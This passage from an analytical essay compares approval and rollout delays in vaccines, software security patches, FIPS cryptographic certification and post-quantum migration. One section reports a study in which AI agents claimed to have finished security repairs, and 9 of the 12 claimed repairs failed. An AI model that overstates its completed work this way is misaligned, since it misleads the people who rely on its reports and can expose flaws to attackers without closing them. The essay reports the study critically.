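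Antibody comparisons leave a gap in the evidence because they rely on the original trials to show the benefit, and most people in those trials had never been exposed to the virus. The same rise in antibodies may prevent far fewer hospital admissions among people who already have some immunity. Observational studies can estimate the remaining benefit, but vaccinated people may differ from others in health or in how readily they see a doctor.

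However, the new demand doesn't fit the vaccine's timetable. If advisers choose a strain in late May and doses are ready in late August, a six-month trial can't produce results until the following spring, even if every participant joins at once. By then the advisers are about to choose the next strain. A trial could show whether yearly boosters help healthy adults in general, and regulators could apply that answer to later versions, but there isn't time to run such a trial on each version before it is used.

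The trial would also have to be large, because severe illness is rare in healthy people. Moderna's influenza trial, described below, needed about 40,800 adults to measure a difference of eight infections per 1,000 people. Critics of the FDA policy added that healthy people often want the vaccine to protect a vulnerable relative, and would lose access while the trials ran. Others objected because the agency announced the change in a journal article without first consulting its outside advisers.

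The restriction remained in August 2026. ABC News reports that the FDA approved Moderna's updated vaccine for everyone aged 65 and over, but for younger people only if they had an underlying condition. Pfizer's approval had the same restriction, with a minimum age of five.

The dispute also reached influenza. In an internal memo in November 2025, Prasad criticised the yearly influenza system for relying on weak surrogate tests and poor effectiveness studies. Twelve former FDA commissioners replied in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the agency's proposed changes would make it harder to keep vaccines up to date. Their concern is understandable for influenza, because requiring a new efficacy trial for each strain change would end yearly updating. Randomising some people each winter between vaccines already on the market would be a less drastic remedy, and would improve the evidence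 without delaying any doses.

### Faster manufacture

Makers of messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines don't need to grow the virus. They make genetic instructions for one of its proteins, and the recipient's cells produce that protein. To change the strain, a company changes the genetic sequence, so production takes weeks instead of months (Park, 2026, *FDA Approves the First mRNA Flu Vaccine*).

Recombinant vaccines are also made without eggs. Their makers put the gene for haemagglutinin into cultured cells, often insect cells, and purify the protein. The FDA approved the first recombinant influenza vaccine, Flublok, in 2013. The method avoids mutations that viruses can pick up while growing in eggs, and can save some weeks of preparation. But Flublok still uses the strains chosen in February, so its recipients gain little from the shorter production time.

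The FDA approved the first mRNA influenza vaccine in the United States, Moderna's mFlusiva, on 5 August 2026 for adults aged 50 and over. The agency had at first refused to review it because Moderna had compared it with a standard-dose vaccine. The FDA did not accept that as the best available care for older Americans, who usually receive a stronger vaccine.

The FDA reversed its position after Moderna agreed to seek ordinary approval for people aged 50 to 64 and accelerated approval for those aged 65 and over. This compromise over the evidence let older people use the vaccine in the coming winter. Moderna must run another trial in the older group, and *FDA nod is just the first hurdle* (Pecci, 2026) notes that continued approval could depend on the result. All nine members of the FDA's advisory committee voted for the vaccine in June (Kim, 2026, *Key FDA committee unanimously recommends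 its first vaccine since 2023*).

In the main trial, 2.0 per cent of people who received mFlusiva caught influenza, compared with 2.8 per cent of those who received the standard vaccine. Moderna calculated a relative reduction of 26.6 per cent. Side effects were more common with mFlusiva. According to Gounder, about 45 per cent of the mFlusiva group reported fatigue, compared with 20 per cent of the other group, and 6.4 per cent had reactions bad enough to stop normal activities, compared with 1.0 per cent. Serious events that investigators attributed to the vaccines were rare in both groups. The trial doesn't show whether mFlusiva is better than the high-dose vaccine for a 70-year-old.

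None of that benefit came from choosing the strain later. The WHO's February recommendation also covers mRNA vaccines, and Pecci says the timing of strain selection limits mFlusiva's advantage. To use the extra speed, the WHO or national regulators would have to choose strains a second time, at a later date, for vaccines that can be made quickly.

The COVID-19 timetable is a reasonable guide to what would then be possible. Those mRNA vaccines take about three months from the advisers' vote to FDA permission, because filling, testing and review follow production. At H3N2's average rate of change, cutting the wait from nine months to three would lower the chance that a new antigenic cluster forms in that time from about 20 per cent to 7 per cent. In the retained-value formula, the total lag would shrink while the yearly replacement interval stayed the same.

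Even a three-month wait might have been too long for subclade K. Experts choosing a strain in June 2025 would have seen few signs of it. If they had chosen in late September, after the WHO reported the ferret results, the first doses would have reached pharmacies around Christmas on the COVID-19 timetable. In England, where the season began early, many people would already have been infected by then. Health services would also have had to persuade people to wait for the new version, or to come back for it after having the old one.

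Politics may slow this development in the United States more than biology does. In 2025, health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longstanding critic of mRNA vaccines, cancelled 22 federal projects to develop them, according to CBS News' *FDA approves Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine after initial pushback*.

### The pandemic vaccines of 2009

Regulators had to approve vaccines much faster in 2009, when a new H1N1 influenza virus spread around the world. European regulators had prepared for this by letting companies submit a "mock-up" file before any pandemic, with trials of a vaccine against a strain such as H5N1 bird flu. Once a pandemic began, the companies could replace the strain and add data as they became available.

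The British company GSK had received approval for such a file in 2008 for its vaccine Pandemrix. Scientists identified the new virus in April 2009, and the European Commission authorised the H1N1 version of Pandemrix in late September. In the United States, the FDA approved pandemic vaccines that month as strain changes to existing seasonal products, and in both places prior preparation had removed most of the approval lag.

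Most of the remaining delay was in production. The vaccine virus at first grew poorly in eggs. American officials had expected 120 million doses by mid-October but cut the forecast to 45 million in August, and deliveries fell short even of that. The autumn wave peaked in late October, before most Americans who wanted the vaccine could get it. Many poorer countries depended on donations through the WHO, which did not begin to arrive until January 2010.

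Pandemrix contained an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. Each dose therefore needed only about a quarter of the usual viral protein, so GSK could make more doses from the same number of eggs. This was a sensible way to shorten the rollout, but it meant giving a relatively new adjuvant to millions of people, including many children, within a few months.

In August 2010, doctors in Sweden and Finland reported an unusual number of children with narcolepsy, a lifelong disorder that causes sudden sleep and, in many patients, sudden loss of muscle control. In Finland, Hanna Nohynek and her colleagues later found about 9 cases a year per 100,000 vaccinated people aged 4 to 19, compared with 0.7 among the unvaccinated. They attributed roughly one case to the vaccine for every 16,000 people vaccinated in that age group. In England, Elizabeth Miller and her colleagues estimated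 the risk at about one case per 55,000 doses.

The cause is still uncertain. Most patients had a particular variant of an immune gene, which suggests that the immune system attacked the brain cells that keep people awake. The adjuvant may have contributed, but a similar GSK vaccine used in Canada with the same adjuvant had a much weaker association with narcolepsy. Cases also rose in Beijing after the pandemic wave, although few patients there had been vaccinated, so infection may sometimes trigger the disorder too.

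An ordinary approval process would probably have missed this harm. If the risk was one in 16,000, a trial that vaccinated 3,000 children would have had about a 17 per cent chance of including at least one case caused by the vaccine. A 95 per cent chance would have required vaccinating about 48,000 children. A single case would not have stood out from the background rate, and doctors often take months or years to diagnose narcolepsy.

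Haste mattered more in how widely the vaccine was used. If the campaign had been slower, or had given different vaccines to different groups of children, doctors might have noticed the pattern after fewer children had received Pandemrix. But a slower campaign would also have left more people unprotected during a pandemic whose severity nobody knew in advance.

Late doses had the worst balance of benefit and risk. England began offering the vaccine to healthy children under five in December 2009, after its autumn wave had peaked. Those children faced whatever risk the vaccine carried after much of the danger it was meant to prevent had passed. In July 2011 the EMA advised doctors to give Pandemrix to people under 20 only if they needed protection against H1N1 and could not get the seasonal vaccine.

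## Software patches and the speed of attackers

A software company can usually release a security patch without anyone's permission, so the approval lag is close to zero. Some medical devices and certified cryptographic products are exceptions. Nearly all of the delay is rollout lag, the time customers take to test and install the patch. Attackers exploit the flaw during that time, and in recent years they have often started before a patch was available.

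### The life of a flaw

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets someone do something the program should prevent, such as reading another customer's files. It can go unnoticed for years. A researcher who finds one usually tells the software's maker privately and agrees to stay silent, often for up to 90 days, while the maker writes and tests a patch. The maker then releases the patch with a public notice about the flaw. Each customer has to learn about the patch, find every machine that needs it, check that it won't break anything, and install it.

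Sometimes attackers find a flaw before the software's maker does. The maker then hears about it from a victim, or from a firm that investigates break-ins, and has to write the patch while the attacks continue. Security specialists call such a flaw a zero-day. An n-day is a flaw that attackers first use after the patch has come out.

Releasing a patch makes n-day attacks easier, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. A patch may change only a few dozen lines out of millions, which leaves them far less code to search. A vague notice doesn't prevent this, and it gives customers less reason to install the patch quickly.

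Knowing where a flaw is doesn't always make it easy to exploit. Pernet's *Threat Actors Are Exploiting Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* describes two flaws that became public in 2023. The first, in a payment add-on for online shops, was simple to exploit, but there were no attacks for more than three months. Then people published working attack code, and attacks began within days and soon reached 1.3 million in a single day. The second was in Fortinet network equipment. Trial attack code appeared within two days, but the first known attack came four months after disclosure, probably because the flaw was much harder to exploit reliably.

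### What time-to-exploit measures

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, tracks time-to-exploit, the number of days from a patch's release to the first known use of the flaw it fixes. The number is negative if attackers used the flaw before the patch came out. Pernet gives Mandiant's averages up to 2023, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the two most recent averages.

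| Period | Mean time-to-exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2020–early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

The average lead of a week that attackers now have over patches covers only flaws they are known to have used, and they never use most flaws. According to Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, attackers exploited 0.8 per cent of the flaws disclosed in 2025. Mandiant's figure for 2023 comes from 138 flaws, 97 zero-days and 41 n-days, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*.

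Averaging zero-days and n-days together also hides how much protection patches can give. Suppose attackers first exploit seven flaws 20 days before their patches come out and three more 40 days after. The mean is −2 days, yet anyone who installs the last three patches within a month of release is protected against those flaws. More zero-days the following year would lower the mean even if attackers got no faster at exploiting patched flaws. Something like this may have happened in 2021–22. Duo's *Time-to-Exploit* quotes Mandiant's researchers as saying that n-day attacks may have become slightly slower in that period, although the overall mean fell from 44 days to 32.

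The mean is also sensitive to a few extreme cases. Seven of the flaws in the 2021–22 figures had no patch, so Mandiant stopped counting their days at the end of the year. Without that rule, the mean would have been 20 days instead of 32. According to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*, the 2023 figure leaves out 15 flaws with unusually long gaps and would be 47 days with them. If that is right, the steepest drop in the series depends heavily on how Mandiant treated outliers. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* adds that many first-use dates are estimates, and that investigators have become better at noticing zero-days, which would lower the mean without a change in attackers' behavior.

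Even so, n-day attacks have probably become faster. CPO Magazine reports that in earlier years at least a quarter of exploited n-days were first used more than six months after disclosure. In 2023 only 2 of 41 were, and attackers exploited 56 per cent of them within a month of the patch. The 30-day wait that Beattie and colleagues suggested in 2002 would have been too long for more than half of those flaws.

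Patching is still worthwhile after the first attack, because the first attackers rarely reach everyone. In 2025 at least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's document-sharing program, SharePoint, before Microsoft patched it in late July, and three more used it afterwards. Customers who patched promptly were too late to stop the first two groups but could still keep out the other three. Munera's *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* summarises an estimate of how long the danger lasts, taken from the telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of data breaches. The chance that attackers will use a flaw again falls by about half after 30 days, halves again after 90 days, and halves once more after about nine months. After a year it is roughly the same as for a flaw that nobody ever exploited.

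A late patch closes the vulnerability but does not remove attackers who have already exploited it. Kutscher, in *M-Trends 2026*, describes intruders who stayed for nearly 400 days using hidden software that routinely survives reboots and standard clean-up. An organisation that patches a zero-day therefore also has to check whether it has already been breached.

### Why installation is getting slower

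Organisations patched their software more slowly as attackers sped up. Verizon studied how about 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists as already used by attackers. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the median time to patch one of these flaws fully rose from 32 days to 43, and that organisations had completely fixed only 26 per cent of them, down from 38 per cent the year before. According to Verizon (2026), 31 per cent of breaches began with an exploited flaw, making this the most common way in, ahead of stolen passwords for the first time.

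The share of listed flaws that organisations fixed fell from 38 per cent in 2024 to 26 per cent in 2025, but a typical organisation may have fixed the same number in both years. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that the median organisation had 11 listed flaws to fix in 2024 and 16 in 2025, and 38 per cent of 11 and 26 per cent of 16 are both about four. This calculation is crude because it multiplies a median by an overall percentage, but it fits what Verizon's lead author, Alex Pinto, said about the results: "'Patch faster' is not an argument anymore. It's impossible."

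The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with records of individual repairs, counting a flaw once for every machine that has it. In 2022 its customers had 69 million such cases, of which 31 million (about 45 per cent) were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw. By 2025 the share had fallen to 35 per cent, but the number had risen to 184 million out of 527 million. Some of the growth in cases may come from Qualys scanning more machines. Abbasi (2026), writing for Qualys in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that the median repair took nine days and had not slowed. The 43-day figure is probably higher because it measures how long an organisation takes to fix its last affected machine. Qualys recommends automated patching, which it also sells.

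Fred Raynal, head of the French security firm Quarkslab, told Pernet that patching 10,000 systems takes organisation, people and time, so installing an available patch usually takes a few days. Many organisations also have an internal approval process, in which a committee must agree to each change and staff may install it only during set hours. This is a sensible precaution for operators whose service must not be interrupted. Raynal gives the example of an energy producer, where an unpatched system is a potential threat but a patch that shuts down the plant leaves a city without power.

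Some patches have to go through several companies. When Google fixes a flaw in Android, the chip maker adapts the fix to its own version, the phone maker adapts it again, and the mobile carrier may make further changes. Raynal says that phones often contain flaws that are six months old. Many makers of medical equipment forbid hospitals to install patches and treat doing so as a breach of the warranty. Old equipment may get no patches because its maker has stopped supporting it or no longer exists.

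Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) found that programming tools had the highest share of unpatched machines, followed by software that runs many virtual computers on one physical machine. The second result makes sense because patching that software can mean moving or stopping every virtual computer that depends on it.

Verizon's data end in October 2025, before the newest AI models made it much easier to find flaws. Those models will add to the number of patches, even where developers first offer the models only to selected defenders. If an organisation can make only a more or less fixed number of repairs a year, it has to get better at choosing which to make first.

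### Three days for the most dangerous flaws

The US government has now made that choice compulsory for its own civilian agencies. On 10 June 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets deadlines by asking four questions about each flaw:

- Can attackers reach the affected machine from the internet?
- Have attackers already used the flaw somewhere?
- Can they automate the whole attack?
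- Would a successful attack give them control of the system?

If the answer to all four is yes, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether anyone has already broken in. Flaws that meet fewer of the criteria get more time, and the least urgent can wait for the next system upgrade. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that CISA tried the scheme on one large agency's flaws. About 1 per cent needed fixing within three days, while 60 per cent could wait for an upgrade.

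If other agencies have similar proportions, this is a good trade-off, because staff would drop or postpone more than half of their urgent work and do a very small part of it much faster. But CISA has given figures for only one agency. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Verizon's data give his doubt some support, since even the best organisations fix only 30 to 40 per cent of listed cases in the first week.

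The 180-day period for agencies to start meeting the deadlines ends on 7 December 2026, so it is too early for compliance results. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that vets cloud services for the US government, chose the same date for its matching rules. An earlier directive also set deadlines and required progress reports, but it did not penalise late agencies, according to SecurityWeek.

A flaw becomes most urgent once attackers have used it, but an agency that waits for evidence of this, as the second criterion requires, will always be too late to protect the first victims. Abbasi reports that some organisations predict which flaws attackers will want to use and patch them before CISA lists them. Qualys's customers did this in 64 million cases in 2025, 30 per cent more than the year before. Their share still fell from 16.6 to 12.1 per cent because the total number of cases grew faster.

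### Repairs that do not hold

Faster patching helps only if the patches work. AI agents can now write patches in hours, and *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these patches withstand an attacker who can read them.

AI agents competed against each other in five software environments. Most contained real flaws with no published description or fix, so the agents could not look up the answer. In the rounds relevant here, the defending agent first tried to repair the program. The attacking agent then saw the repair and tried to break in again, and the defender could study the attacker's earlier attempts. This resembles what happens after a public patch, except that the attacker tried to defeat the patched program instead of looking for unpatched machines. The defender changed the code in 117 rounds, and the attacker won 115 of them.

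The scoring behind that result favoured the attacker. A defender had to stop the attack, keep the program working and produce code that could be built into a running program. If the repair failed either of the last two requirements, the attacker won without breaking in. Heldt and colleagues examined only five rounds in detail, so they can't say how many of the 115 were real break-ins past a working repair. In one clear case they describe, a test confirmed that the repair stopped the original attack, but the attacker then read the repair and found a way around it.

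The rounds are not independent either, because the same agents kept working on the same evolving program from one round to the next. A weakness in one repair could therefore make the defender lose several rounds in a row. Heldt and colleagues also chose software they knew well rather than a random sample.

In a separate measurement from the same study, at least one other attack succeeded in 92 of 524 test periods (18 per cent) after a defender had stopped the original attack. Those periods include unfinished repairs, so the figure isn't directly comparable with 115 out of 117, but it is a reason to doubt that nearly every round ended in a clever bypass. On 209 flaws that were already public, three AI systems produced patches that stopped the original attack in 57 to 85 per cent of cases.

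In the unpublished environments, agents said they had completed a repair in 12 cases where the score was known, and 9 of those repairs failed to earn full marks. A company that releases AI-written patches based only on the agent's report may show attackers where a flaw is without closing it. An independent test, including a fresh attempt to break the repaired program, would delay release somewhat but seems well worth it.

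### CrowdStrike's faulty update

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. The insurance firm Parametrix put the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

The update was a small data file listing suspicious behaviour for CrowdStrike's program to look for. CrowdStrike sends out such files several times a day because attackers keep changing their methods. This one contained rules that required 21 pieces of information, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. When the program looked for the missing one, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. The software CrowdStrike used to check new files was also written as if all 21 would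 be supplied, so it let the file through.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the affected computers crashed each time they restarted, before they could download the correction. Staff had to repair them one at a time, often by hand. The mistake was quick to discover but very expensive to undo, so releasing the file met only half of Collingridge's test for an easily corrected decision.

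Prior approval by an outside body would be a poor remedy, because no certifier could review several files a day quickly enough for them to remain useful. Staged rollout, in which the company sends an update to a small share of machines and continues only if they keep working, causes far less delay. CrowdStrike already let customers delay new versions of its main program, but it sent the data files to everyone at once. If it had first sent this file to a random 1 per cent of the machines that crashed, and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The other customers would have received the new rules an hour late. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files and given customers more control over when they receive them.

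Staged rollout also deals with the free-rider problem that Beattie and colleagues noticed, because the company chooses who goes first, preferably at random.

For a patch that closes a flaw, however, the stages have to be short. The first customers to receive it may include attackers, who can study it while everyone else waits. A two-week first stage would leave most customers exposed to a flaw that is effectively public. A stage of a few hours is much safer and would catch an immediate crash like CrowdStrike's, but it would miss faults that take weeks to appear, as many did in Beattie and colleagues' data. For an urgent patch, it is probably better to accept that risk and make the old version easy to restore.

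### Protection without a patch

Some defences work before anyone knows about a flaw. The most important is network segmentation, which divides an organisation's computers into groups and allows only necessary traffic between them. A web server may need to get prices from a database, but it doesn't need to contact the payroll system or the backups. If attackers take over the web server through a zero-day, they have to find another way to reach those systems.

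Network separation stays useful much longer than a list of known attacks, because it doesn't depend on which flaw the attackers use. Mandiant recommended it in response to the falling time-to-exploit, as did Pinto when presenting Verizon's slower patching times. It is often the only good option for equipment the owner can't patch. For example, a hospital can put an old scanner on a part of the network where it can reach only the image archive.

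Backups need the strictest separation. Help Net Security describes a case in which attackers took passwords from backup servers and wiped millions of backup files. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* advises keeping backups separate from the organisation's main login system, so that an attacker who steals one administrator's password can't destroy both the working data and the backups.

The weak point of a separated network is the equipment on its boundary. Firewalls and remote-access gateways have to face the internet, often can't run ordinary security software, and have become frequent targets. One group used two different zero-days in the same remote-access product within three months. Separation also weakens as staff open connections for new projects and forget to close them.

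Organisations can also switch off a vulnerable feature, block the traffic an attack needs, or disconnect a machine from the internet until a patch is ready. These measures are crude and sometimes interrupt work, but staff can usually apply them within hours and reverse them just as quickly. Under the American directive, a machine taken off the public internet no longer meets one of the four criteria, so the agency should get more time to test the patch.

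## Certified cryptography that needs new certification when changed

A company can release most security patches as soon as they are ready, but encryption software for the US government is an exception. Federal agencies must protect sensitive data with cryptography certified under Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140. Each certificate covers only specific versions of a product, so when the maker fixes a flaw, the fixed version has no certificate.

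### What the certificate covers

The standard applies to cryptographic modules, the parts of products that encrypt data, sign messages and manage the secret keys. A module can be a software library, a chip or a complete device. The vendor hires an accredited laboratory to test the module. The laboratory then sends a report to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run together. According to NIST's *Process from Vendor to Validation*, two government reviewers read the report once the fee has arrived, and send comments to the laboratory until they are satisfied. The certificate normally lasts five years.

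Buyers have good reason to want this check, because text encrypted with a weak key looks just as random as text encrypted with a strong one. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) credits the programme with driving a generation of worthless products off the market. But the check covers only whether the module runs approved algorithms correctly, can erase its keys and tests itself when it starts. It does not cover the application around the module or the people who manage the keys.

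Reviewers have also missed serious faults. One certified model of the YubiKey, a small device for logging in, was weaker than the ordinary consumer model because of a flaw in the self-tests that the standard requires. Reviewers seem to catch some kinds of fault well and others hardly at all, which limits how much a long review can achieve.

### A certified version with known flaws

OpenSSL is a free library that a large part of the internet uses for encryption. Its developers began the validation of version 3.1.2 in 2022 and received the certificate in March 2025, according to OpenSSL (2025). By then they had released later versions that fixed three flaws in the certified module, as OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* shows.

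One of the three concerns ECDSA, a common method of signing messages. The time the module takes to sign depends slightly on secret numbers, so an attacker who measures it precisely may learn something about the signing key. Version 3.1.8 fixes this but has no certificate. An agency could install it anyway or keep version 3.1.2, which has the flaw but also a certificate valid until March 2030.

As a workaround, OpenSSL suggests that agencies keeping the certified version avoid using it for these signatures where an attacker could be running programs in the same data centre. That is easy for an office with its own locked server room, but much harder for a cloud company that rents neighbouring machines to strangers. Two more flaws in the module became known in 2026. One may leak leftover contents of memory, and the second makes the module skip part of a check on the other party's key. The workarounds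 for both require programmers to add a check to their own software.

OpenSSL eases the dilemma by keeping the certified module separate from the rest of the library. Of the 69 flaws it has listed since the release of version 3.1.2, only five affect that module. An agency can fix the others by updating the rest of OpenSSL without changing the module. Makers of routers and firewalls often certify the whole device, so they can repair less without changing the certified part.

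Certifying a repair can take most of a year. An earlier flaw could crash the module on certain ARM processors. OpenSSL released the repaired version, 3.0.9, at the end of May 2023, and OpenSSL (2024) announced the updated certificate the following January. OpenSSL had rated the flaw as low severity, so the eight-month wait probably did little harm. The same wait would be dangerous for a flaw that attackers wanted to use, since they often strike within a month of the patch. The updated certificate also still covered the old version, 3.0.8, so an agency could keep using the flawed version and remain compliant.

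### Time spent in the queue

FedRAMP, which vets cloud services, gave the length of the queue in July 2026. NIST's own lists give it for late November.

| Stage | July 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory testing | 234 modules | 226 modules |
| Government review | 285 modules | 182 modules |

The review list shrank by more than a third in four months, which suggests that reviewers were working through the backlog. The testing list hardly changed. Some modules have been on it since March 2024, but their time on the list is a poor guide to how long testing takes. NIST describes the list as a marketing service for vendors and does not know when the laboratories will submit their reports, so some of the oldest projects may have stalled.

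The review list also shows that, of the 174 modules NIST named on 24 November, 50 were waiting for the laboratory to deal with reviewers' comments and another 15 were waiting for a new submission. More government reviewers would do little to speed up these 65 modules.

The Intel FNIC Control Plane Cryptographic Module spent at least 341 days on the official list before reaching the final step on 14 May 2026, mostly waiting for review. According to its page on sec-certs, a site that archives the official lists, it was awaiting review on 7 June 2025 and stayed in that state for 250 days. Reviewers then had it for 50 days, and the laboratory took another 40 to deal with their comments.

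In the review formula, k is the rate at which reviewers remove expected harm, and it is zero while a module waits for a reviewer. Reviewers therefore caught no faults in the first 250 days, nearly three-quarters of the total time, and removing that wait would not have reduced safety.

A long queue can also hold several versions of the same product. Apple's modules for version 27 of its operating systems entered laboratory testing in October, and its modules for version 26 were still under review in late November. By the time Apple receives a certificate for one version, many of its customers may already be using the next.

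A deadline added to the pressure in 2026. The programme had been validating modules under a newer edition of the standard, FIPS 140-3, since September 2020. On 21 September 2026, it moved all remaining certificates under the old edition, FIPS 140-2, to a historical list (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). Agencies should not include modules from that list in new purchases.

OpenSSL 3.0.9 lost its certificates that day and version 3.1.2 kept its own, although neither module had become weaker and the same five known flaws affect both. Until November, 3.1.2 was the only version with an active certificate in OpenSSL's own name.

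### Ways around the queue

In 2024 the programme began to offer interim validation to some modules that had waited a long time. These modules received a certificate after a lighter review, but it lasted two years instead of five. Agencies get products sooner this way, but the lighter review catches fewer of the laboratories' mistakes, and vendors return to the queue sooner.

A shorter procedure also exists for repairs to publicly listed flaws. The laboratory concentrates on what the repair changed and does not have to retest the whole module. But the agency must still wait for a laboratory and then for the government. If most of the delay comes from waiting for a reviewer, a smaller test saves little time unless the repair also moves ahead in the queue.

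NIST already automates the tests of individual algorithms by sending a cryptographic module many inputs and checking its answers. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026) shows the limits of this automation. Geomys maintains the cryptographic module for the programming language Go. By February 2026 the module's new version had passed all its algorithm and functional tests, but Geomys could not submit it for review because it lacked a separate certificate for its source of random numbers. The laboratory had not asked for data that might be required by new test procedures, which Geomys could not find published anywhere. The module received its certificate in November, about nine months after release, and faster algorithm tests would have made almost no difference to that date.

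In January 2025, FedRAMP announced a policy, described in its *Focusing on Delivery* (2025), that generally puts fixing known flaws ahead of certification when a cloud company can't have both. The company may use newer versions of a certified module, called its "update stream", before those versions are certified. SafeLogic's *fedramp 20x makes cryptography compliance process easier* quotes one of the conditions, which is that each updated major version must be submitted for validation within six months of its release.

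This preference is sensible because a security repair usually changes a small part of a module that a laboratory has already tested. The repair is fairly unlikely to introduce a serious new fault, while attackers can read about the old one. The policy is less convincing for a major new version with a lot of untested code, which is presumably why the six-month condition exists. The policy also applies only to cloud services that go through FedRAMP, so it does not help an agency that buys a firewall for its own building.

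FedRAMP was less helpful about the retirement of the old certificates. In July 2026 it told cloud companies they could move to a module with a new certificate, stay on the old module, or move early to a new module still in the queue. It said it "cannot and will not help you make a decision here." A company that stayed on the old module or moved early had to record that choice as an open vulnerability.

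Recording the choice lets a company act at once and tells its government customers what it did. But a sound module whose certificate has just expired gets the same label as one with a flaw that attackers know how to use, so an agency reading the list still has to work out which entries matter. FedRAMP's *cryptographic module use* rules (2026) at least require companies to document whether each service uses a certified module or an update stream, with a grace period until 1 June 2027.

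### The move to post-quantum cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, according to Anthropic (2026), so the hazard grew because somebody discovered them. The companies told the US government first, did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public. Without knowing the algorithms or the resources an attack would need, outsiders can't estimate how long the affected cryptography will remain useful.

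Anthropic and OpenAI both support a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that experts expect to be too hard for even a large quantum computer to solve. NIST's two main post-quantum standards are ML-KEM, which two computers use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which is used to sign messages. The new weaknesses do not affect either standard. Both companies plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

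Three days before that announcement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged the owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up the same move. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new purchases for those systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. An executive order earlier in the year had brought forward the deadline for the federal government as a whole to finish the move, from 2035 to 2030.

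Few certified modules include post-quantum algorithms. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) examined 854 certificate records under the new edition of the standard in December and found 23 that cover ML-KEM or ML-DSA. Seventeen are software modules and six are hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that protect an organisation's most important keys. ML-KEM appears in 22 of the 23 and ML-DSA in 14.

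Delays in certification do more lasting damage to encryption than to signatures. An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later, so secrets sent before an organisation adopts ML-KEM may be permanently exposed. Signatures are at risk only once somebody can forge them, and organisations can usually replace their signing keys before then. The shortage of certified modules is less severe for encryption than for signatures.

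The validation queue held back systems that need certified cryptography. OpenSSL released its first version with post-quantum algorithms in April 2025. It submitted the module for validation that October, when laboratory testing was complete and only the government's review remained (OpenSSL, 2025). The certificate arrived in November 2026, 19 months after the release and about 13 months after the submission. Browsers and other products that don't need a certificate could use post-quantum key agreement in the meantime.

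The long review did at least give OpenSSL time to update the module before it was certified. OpenSSL had submitted version 3.5.4, but the certificate covers version 3.5.9, which fixes both of the module flaws that came to light in 2026.

Slow approval is now less of an obstacle for organisations that build their own software. Eight software certificates cover ML-DSA, six from November. Other vendors can put their own name on OpenSSL's certificate if they leave the module unchanged, but testing it on an additional operating system requires another submission.

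Organisations that buy finished products may have to wait much longer. Hurst gives the example of a product with its own built-in copy of OpenSSL. Updating OpenSSL on the computer doesn't update that copy, so the customer must wait for the manufacturer to build, test and ship a new version. A new kind of signature also requires the computers at the other end to be able to check it. Much of the remaining delay is therefore rollout lag, which faster certification would not remove.

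Agencies may have to repeat this process. In the week of the NSA's warning, Anthropic published research that weakened the mathematics behind both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It did not break either standard in practice, but Otto quotes the company as "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. The NSA's advice accordingly stressed that cryptography should be easy to replace as well as strong. One way to do this is to certify a spare algorithm before anyone needs it. OpenSSL's version 3.5 also includes SLH-DSA, a signature method that rests on different mathematics. If a module's certificate covers both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, an agency can switch between them without waiting for a new certificate.

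## AI medical devices and changes approved in advance

An AI medical device usually stays the same after approval, while the patients and equipment around it change. The FDA can approve a plan for changes in advance, as it does for resistance tests, so that makers can update a device without a new application each time.

A diagnostic model learns from past patients, so it may become less accurate when a hospital buys new scanners, serves an older population or changes which patients it sends for a scan. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used program that warned of sepsis, because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and the program was raising too many false alarms. *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis* describes a less noticeable failure, in which a skin-lesion model's probabilities became less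 reliable for a different group of patients.

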